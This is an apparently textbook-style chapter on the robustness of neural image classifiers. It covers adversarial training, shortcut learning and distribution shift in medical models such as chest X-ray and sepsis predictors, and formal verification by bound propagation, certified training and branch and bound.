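### Adversarial training and its price

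One defence has survived all of this: adversarial training, which fits the model to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 with one-step attacks and cut the error rate under such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large ε, networks trained in this way learn to handle the one-step examples and have no resistance to PGD. They proposed solving

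min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice the training program takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current weights, changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples, and moves on to the next batch. The attacks must be fresh each time because the weights keep changing.

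Training with seven PGD steps per batch takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The model may also have to be much larger, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks failed to learn when trained against PGD and assigned every picture to the same category.

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. In 2017, their network scored 95.2% after normal training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack with ε = 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with the 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. Its last column gives the average accuracy lost by all the leaderboard's models for that dataset,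 relative to ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no one has published an ordinary score for the same design. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 loss shrinks to 14.0 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress seems to have slowed, or at least moved elsewhere.

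Even the best CIFAR-10 model classifies 18% of all the pictures correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly when an attacker changes them by about 3% of the brightness range. The true figure may be higher, because a better attack could find more errors. Testing with attacks therefore gives an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, while a proof of robustness gives a lower bound. Training against changes capped at each pixel gives only limited resistance to changes measured in other ways.

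### Why the weakness persists

The linear explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many of the network's linear regions, more than lines in random directions do. The network is therefore not linear over that distance, although a one-step attack can succeed if the gradient's signs stay mostly correct. The arithmetic with 10,000 inputs also assumes that the margin stays at 0.8 as inputs are added, but a higher-resolution picture might well have a larger margin. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) looks instead at the angle of the boundary between categories, which can tilt until it lies very close to the data.

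Another explanation is that models rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile. Suppose one obvious feature of a picture gives the right category 90% of the time, and the picture also contains 10,000 faint patterns, each averaging +0.02 in one category and −0.02 in the other, with random variation of about 1. Each faint pattern is nearly useless alone, but their sum averages ±200 with a variation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore favour the faint patterns. An attacker who shifts each one by 0.04 towards the wrong category reverses the average, and the model is then right 2.3% of the time. A model that used only the obvious feature would withstand the attack but score 90%. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues concluded that this trade-off is inherent and not a result of poor training. The explanation also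 accounts for transfer, since separately trained networks can pick up the same faint patterns.

Another possible explanation is that robust models need more data. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard used extra training data. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many categories, so each category has a tenth of the examples, and robust models do much worse on it. That fits the explanation, but 100 categories are also harder to tell apart than 10.

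A classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible, even if no one yet knows how to train it. The most pessimistic explanation of adversarial examples, which is geometric, implies otherwise. If an input consists of 10,000 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a typical input lies about 100 from the centre. If a model is wrong on just 1% of such inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, however the errors are arranged. Cutting the error rate to one in a billion raises that distance only to about 6. If photographs were distributed this way, no realistic gain in accuracy would remove adversarial examples, but people would be just as vulnerable. Since people mostly read the altered pictures correctly, real photographs must be distributed differently.

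## Testing the model under conditions unlike its training data

Models also fail without being attacked, for instance because a hospital has bought a new scanner or begun to see different patients. These changes cause a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The earlier example of a lesion classifier that fails on one type of camera shows why an ordinary test score can't predict how well a model will perform under such a shift.

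### Three ways the data can change

The inputs may change while the right answers stay the same. A new scanner, for example, may produce darker pictures of the same diseases.

An outcome may also be more or less common than in the training data. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases from X-rays and correctly clears 90% of other patients. At a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, it raises 306 correct alarms and 66 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 82% of its alarms are right. At a hospital where only 1% have pneumonia, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 8% are right. The model's error rates are the same at both hospitals, but doctors at the second would soon ignore its alarms.

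Finally, the relation between inputs and correct labels may change. One hospital may record pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions it as a possibility, while another records it only after a firm finding. The same image can then have a different correct label at each hospital, so the developer needs new labels to measure the model's performance.

### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink predicts cancer well in old photographs, but it won't be there if the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

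Suppose a cue agrees with the right answer in 95% of test cases. The model is 98% accurate on those cases and 40% accurate on the other 5%, so its test accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951, or about 95%. At a site where the cue agrees only half the time, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.69, or 69%. A second model that ignores the cue and is 90% accurate everywhere would score lower on the original test, but higher wherever the cue agrees in fewer than 86% of cases.

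Removing one irrelevant cue may not stop a model from relying on others. Researchers at Dartmouth Health found that a model could appear to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. One of them, Brandon Hill, said that when they stopped the model from learning one irrelevant cue, it learned another that it had not used before.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai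 had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The same network had an AUC of only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure is higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. The AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

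Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for over 99.9% of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. To test whether pneumonia models use such clues, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

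| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia images, so the decline in the last column could be chance. But the gap between the two columns is too large to be chance, and it appears only when the hospital helps predict the disease.

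The problem can arise even when a model is developed for a single hospital. A network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through them by hand.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten large models that others adapt for reading tissue slides. The models' internal values predicted the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of twenty such models in which correcting for staining and other differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in performance.

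### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical-record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that the model caught 33% of cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, for every 1,000 stays, the model would catch about 23 of 70 sepsis cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

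Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order, like the ink around a lesion, shows that a doctor already suspects a problem. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations.

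In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. Even when each system used its own setting, only 13% to 26% of alarms were correct.

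These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The new version is clearly better, but as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Retraining a model with the same data and design can change how well it performs under a shift. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently under other conditions. Suppose two thermometers always agree in the training and test data. A model can rely on the first, the second or their average and get the same test score. If the second thermometer later reads 10 degrees too high, these three models will be off by 0, 10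 and 5 degrees, respectively.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Only 287 pictures came from that camera, but the small sample does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

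Test results under shifted conditions no longer apply once the model is retrained, and the same is true of ordinary test results. But the developer can make use of the variation between training runs by training several copies and keeping the one that performs best under those conditions, as long as fresh data is left to measure its performance.

### How to test for a shift

A random split puts images from every scanner into both the training and test data, so the developer should instead hold out whole sites, or everything recorded after a certain date. One held-out site is not much evidence, as the differences between the four health systems show. With data from five hospitals, the developer can train five times, holding out a different hospital each time, and report all five results.

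The developer should also report accuracy for the worst subgroup, which in the shortcut example is 40%, compared with an average of 95%. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. Ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst group. Kumar's method alters each training picture in a fixed way and gives more weight to those whose predicted label flips, since these tend to be the ones with misleading backgrounds. This raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8% without requiring group labels.

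Subgroups are often too small to measure well. If 50 of 1,000 test cases lack the cue, an accuracy of 40% on them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that, with only two cases in a minority group, a search over many models may select one that got both right by luck. A model that guesses at random between two answers has a one-in-four chance of getting both cases right.

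Average results on a new dataset can hide a subgroup that has no name but on which models behave differently. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Models that did better on the first four collections generally did better on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a program to search the fifth collection for X-rays on which this pattern reversed, using some models for the search and others to check the result. On a selection of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the fifth collection, the correlation was −0.60.

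This reversal did not appear in random selections of pictures or in the most often misclassified ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. In a collection of sketches, though, the program could reverse the pattern on only about 6% of the pictures. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes a co-author as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model" for up to 75% of new data. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.60 shows only a tendency across many models, not that the best one came last.

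A developer can find out what causes a failure by changing one factor at a time. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays in ten ways, including brightness, contrast, blur and rotation, at three strengths each. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds a single disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Tests with the program showed that models were using one disease as a cue for another, and training on the edited images removed this shortcut.

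### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No set of tests covers everything, so a model in use also needs a detector that passes unfamiliar inputs to a person. Such inputs are easy to detect when they differ obviously from the training data. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* reports 97.5% accuracy in spotting X-rays taken from the side. But a clinic mainly wants to know when the model is wrong, which is not the same as knowing when an input is unfamiliar.

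*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to detect failures in a model that outlines the liver in CT scans. Reviewers judged 18 of 500 outlines to be failures. Detectors based on the model's confidence had AUCs of 0.37 to 0.64, little better than guessing and sometimes worse. The best detector compared the outlines drawn by five networks, each trained on a different part of the data, and measured how much of their surfaces agreed to within 2 millimetres. Its AUC was 0.97 on scans from the researchers' hospital and 1.00 on scans from elsewhere.

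This detector caught all 18 failures, but about four in five of its alarms were false. By the rule of three, this result is consistent with a miss rate of about one in six. The detector depends on the five networks disagreeing, so it would probably fail if they had all learned the same shortcut. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that many detectors miss errors when a strong shortcut keeps the model confident.

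Other tools monitor a released model by comparing whole batches of inputs with earlier data. In tests by Badea and colleagues, an alarm based on a network's internal values went off for 97% of the image changes, and one based on its outputs went off for 52%. The researchers also changed the internal values in ways that didn't affect the last layer's output. The internal-value alarm went off all six times, and the output alarm never did. An internal-value alarm is therefore a reason to check some recent cases by hand, but it doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. The statistical guarantees that conformal prediction attaches to a model's answers can also fail under a shift.

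### What a proof can cover

Formal methods can help with shifts that a formula can describe. A change in brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, so the developer can add a first layer that calculates the altered picture from b, leaving the verifier only one number to vary. This kind of proof can succeed where a proof of local robustness fails. The earlier linear model had 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a total of 0.8. If every input can change independently by up to ε, the total can fall by 100ε, so the answer is safe only for ε below 0.008. If 5,100 of the weights are positive and 4,900 negative, a uniform change of b moves the total by only 2b, so the answer is safe for any brightness change smaller than 0.4.

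Sensor drift can be just as simple. If a sensor's readings may all be up to 5% too high or too low, the layer multiplies them by one number between 0.95 and 1.05. Rotation is harder because pixel values do not change in proportion to the angle. The verifier has to calculate limits for each pixel over one small range of angles at a time.

Testers can also bound accuracy over a set of nearby distributions. If only the mix of known groups changes, accuracy can't fall below that of the worst group, which is 40% in the shortcut example. If a shift replaces at most a share δ of the cases, accuracy can fall by at most δ. In the same example, reducing the cue's agreement from 95% of cases to half replaces 45% of them, so this bound guarantees 50% accuracy, while the actual accuracy is 69%. These figures assume the original accuracies are exact, and a real bound needs a margin for sampling error.

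A new scanner may alter every picture slightly, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Proofs of local robustness are more helpful here. Suppose the model gets 60% of test pictures right and a verifier proves that these answers stay the same under any change up to ε. Accuracy should then stay near 60% or above under any shift that changes each picture by at most ε and leaves its right answer unchanged.

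A robustness proof around known inputs covers only the changes included in it. When Mount Sinai's emergency department inverted the brightness of its pictures, a pixel with brightness 0.1 became 0.9, a change that no robustness proof with ε = 0.1 would cover. A proof can also succeed for a model that relies on a shortcut. If a model predicts pneumonia from a hospital's metal token, small changes to the pixels leave the token visible, so the model could be provably robust around every X-ray from that hospital without using the lungs.

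## Proving robustness by bounding every layer

The quickest way to prove a property is bound propagation, in which the verifier works through the network layer by layer and calculates limits that each value must stay within. If the limits on the output exclude every forbidden value, the verifier has proved the property. It is difficult to make the limits tight enough to do this.

### A worked example

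Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

We can treat y as the correct category's score minus the score of the only other category. To prove local robustness around the point (0, 0) with ε = 1, we need to show that y is positive for every allowed input.

The simplest approach, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. The output is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is too low to prove robustness.

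The true minimum is 0.5. h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2. When both units are positive, their sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, the sum is just that unit's value, which is also at most 2. Interval analysis doesn't find this limit because it computes a separate range for each unit, without tracking that both depend on x₂.

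Straight lines preserve some of this connection. Let z be the value that enters a ReLU, with limits l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided. Its graph is then flat from (l, 0) to the origin and rises from there to (u, u). The line that joins the two endpoints is never below the graph, and it rises by u over a distance of u − l, so

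h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, which gives h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two units gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The x₂ terms cancel, and y is now at least −0.5, which is better but still not a proof. The remaining error comes from the line, which has a height of 1 at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0.

Tighter bounds allow proofs for larger ε. If each input can vary by r instead of 1, intervals give a lower bound on y of 2.5 − 4r, and lines give 2.5 − 3r. The true minimum is 2.5 − 2r. The property therefore holds for any r below 1.25, but intervals can prove it only for r below 0.625, and lines only for r below about 0.83.

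### The general procedure

To bound a layer using intervals, suppose the values entering it have midpoints c and can vary by r on either side. If the layer has weights W and constants b, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and can vary by |W|r on either side, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of each range, then repeats the calculation for the next layer.

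Linear bounds usually start from the output and work backwards, which is called back-substitution. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier does the following:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each undecided unit with its upper line if its weight is negative, or with a lower line if its weight is positive. The lower line can be any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, since no such line rises above the ReLU.
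3. Rewrite each z as a weighted sum of the layer before, collect terms, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. The result has the form a·x + c. Its smallest value within ε of x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

In the example, the result is 0.5 − x₁, and its smallest value is −0.5.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier has to bound every hidden layer in this way before it can bound the output. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026). Under mild conditions, according to the paper, back-substitution gives the same bounds as a standard linear-programming solver using the same lines, but much faster.

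### Zonotopes, DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN

Zonotopes track shared inputs by writing every quantity as a sum of terms that each vary between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the values entering the ReLUs are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Each undecided ReLU adds a new term for its own uncertainty, so h₁ becomes 0.5(e₁ + e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₃. This describes the band between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, where z = e₁ + e₂. The resulting bounds on y are −0.5 and 3.5. The true maximum is 2.5, and interval bounds give this value exactly because their lower bounds on h₁ and h₂ are 0.

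DeepPoly and CROWN let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. They typically use a slope for the lower line that leaves the smallest area between the two. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) credits this freedom for their tighter results compared with DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, and Fast-Lin, which uses parallel lines.

Huan Zhang, who now leads α,β-CROWN, developed CROWN during an internship at IBM. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) reported in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that CROWN could certify an ε up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 units, while Reluplex, an exact method of the time, could take several hours for 300 units. CROWN also works for smooth activation functions, which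 have no flat pieces.

Choosing the line with the smallest area is only a guess at which line will give the best final bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the errors from poor slopes compound from layer to layer. α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced, gives each undecided unit its own slope α and adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. In the example, the upper bound on y is 2.5 plus twice the larger of the two slopes. Slopes of 1 give 4.5, and slopes of 0 give 2.5, which is exact. Both choices have the same area, so the area rule gives no reason to prefer either, but gradient steps would move the slopes toward 0.

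Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can't produce a false proof.

| Method | Limits on y in the example | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 to 2.5 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 to 3.5 | Grows with each undecided unit, which adds a term |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | −0.5 to 2.5 or 4.5 | Back-substitution for every layer |
| α-CROWN | −0.5 to 2.5 | Back-substitution again at each gradient step |
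| Exact answer | 0.5 to 2.5 | Can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units |

*Position* (2025), a paper on whether certificates make models secure, describes interval bounds as more general and linear relaxations as typically tighter. Both kinds of bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute several and keep the tightest.

### "Unknown" does not mean "unsafe"

A lower bound of −0.5 can be lower than any output the network actually produces. The linear bound 0.5 − x₁ is lowest at x₁ = 1, but the network outputs y = 0.5 there for every x₂. The verifier has no counterexample, so it should return "unknown". *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) attributes this result to the remaining gap between the relaxation and the network. When the bound is negative, verifiers such as α,β-CROWN split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues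 (2026) describe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*.

A verifier can fail to prove robustness for nearly all the pictures on which an attack finds no error. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255. The network classified 73.3% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, but a verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500, even with case splitting and up to ten minutes per picture.

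### How tight the bounds can get

Relaxing one unit at a time can't prove that y is positive in the example. The triangle between the ReLU's graph and its upper line is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, and it still allows h₁ + h₂ = 3. Redesigning the network doesn't always help. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that this triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

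Considering both units together solves the example. Intervals allow the values entering the two ReLUs to be anywhere in a square from −2 to 2, but the network's inputs can only produce values in the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, which has half the area. The upper lines must hold even at the corner (2, 2), which no input reaches. A verifier that considers only the diamond can use h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which proves that y is at least 0.5.

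This can also fail when more layers follow. In an example from Mao and colleagues, two units can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), which is halfway between them. The rest of the network calculates |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the two outputs u₁ and u₂. This sum is at least 1 for every output the units can produce, but 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation can't give a lower bound above 0. Mao and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, even if the relaxation treats all the units in any fixed number of layers together. Exact bounds become possible if the verifier divides the input set into suitable parts, or if the developer adds certain extra units that leave the network's outputs unchanged.

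Joint relaxations take a lot of computation, so researchers are looking for versions that take less, such as the one in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026). The largest recent gains are for changes measured by their total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input) instead of by the largest change to any one input. The allowed inputs then form a ball, and intervals replace it with a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For a digit picture with 784 pixels, √n is 28.

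*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the slanted shape that a layer's weights give to the input set, like the diamond in the example. It then optimises the slope and height of each linear bound for that shape. Doing this exactly would require solving a large matrix problem at every step, so the method uses a stricter condition that is quicker to check.

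They tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of total length up to 32/255. α-CROWN proved robustness for 0.5% of the pictures and the new method for 39.5%, though it took about 25 seconds per picture instead of 2.5. With case splitting, the new method reached 49%, compared with 12.5% for β-CROWN, an established method that also splits cases. PGD attacks showed that the true figure is at most 63.5%, so the new method leaves a much smaller gap, of 14.5 percentage points. A total length of 32/255 is also small, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a total length of about 443/255.

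### Training networks that are easy to bound

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Certified training calculates the loss from a verifier's bounds instead of the network's actual scores. With two categories, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct category's lead. In the example, the lead is 2.5 at the central input (0, 0), so the usual loss there is 0.08. At the worst allowed input, the lead is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The interval bound of −1.5 on the lead gives a loss of 1.70.

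While adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is 1.70 here. For instance, it might change the output to y = 2.5 − 0.6h₁ − 0.6h₂. The interval bound would then be 2.5 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.1, so intervals alone would prove the property. But the output would also respond less to its inputs, which makes it harder for a network to tell similar categories apart. This is probably part of why certified training lowers ordinary accuracy.

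Intervals give the loosest bounds but work best for training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Training on intervals alone still costs too much accuracy, so current methods minimise a mixture:

(1 − w) × (loss under attack) + w × (loss from interval bounds)

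The mixture may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from a verifier that the developer runs after training.

Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a second network with the same structure to give the same answers on attacked pictures as the teacher gives on the originals, and add the interval loss to this training. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, they tried values of w from 0.0005 to 0.05. As they lowered w, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose up to a point and then fell sharply. The table shows their main results, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

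| Data and ε | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the second network's ordinary accuracy is 20 points lower than its teacher's. In return, its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy are less than one point apart, so the developer knows almost exactly how robust it is. The teacher scored 42.0% under attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. SortNet, a different design that limits how quickly the output can change, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at this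 ε.

Results are worse on more varied images. De Palma achieved 14.1% certified accuracy with ε = 1/255 on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Ordinary accuracy was only 28.6%, which few developers would accept.

Progress is also slower than the published records suggest. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods equally carefully. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, plain interval training, a 2018 method, reached 35.4% certified accuracy, within half a percentage point of the result in the table. Newer methods help more when ε is small. Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of tuning on the same pictures used to report accuracy. Their results were always worse when they tuned on separate pictures, so the published figures are probably somewhat too high.

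There may also be a ceiling on certified accuracy that no training method can pass. If some pictures could plausibly belong to either of two categories, every classifier will get some of them wrong, and requiring the same answer throughout an ε-ball adds to the overlap. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate that this limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49%. They compare this with a best result of 62.84% at ε = 2/255. The record in the table is now within 2.5 points of their ceiling. However, the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.3% under attack at the much larger ε of 8/255. This doesn't refute the estimate, but if the estimate is right, the attacks must have missed many errors. The estimate also depends on how much the categories overlap, which is hard to measure from a limited set of pictures,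 so the true ceiling is probably higher.

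## Getting an exact answer by splitting into cases

Bound propagation was inconclusive for the small network. The network's output, y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, never falls below 0.5, but linear bounds show only that y ≥ −0.5. The bounds are loose because each ReLU may be active (passing its input on) or inactive (returning 0), and a single straight line has to cover both cases. A verifier can instead handle each case separately, where the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation.

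### Splitting the small network

The verifier can start with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, y is at least 0.5 in this case.

If x₁ + x₂ is 0 or more, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but h₂ could still be active or inactive. Its upper line gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at the point (1, 1), so the lower bound on y is still −0.5. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2. Otherwise both units are active, and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. In both cases, y is at least 0.5.

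The three cases cover every allowed input, so the property holds, and the bound now equals the true minimum. The general method, branch and bound, works like this:

1. Run a quick attack such as PGD, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bounds exclude every forbidden value, stop, because the property holds.
3. Choose an undecided unit or an input, and split the problem in two.
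4. Bound each part, and discard any part that the bounds prove or that contains no inputs.
5. In each remaining part, run the network on the input where the bound is lowest. If the output is forbidden, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
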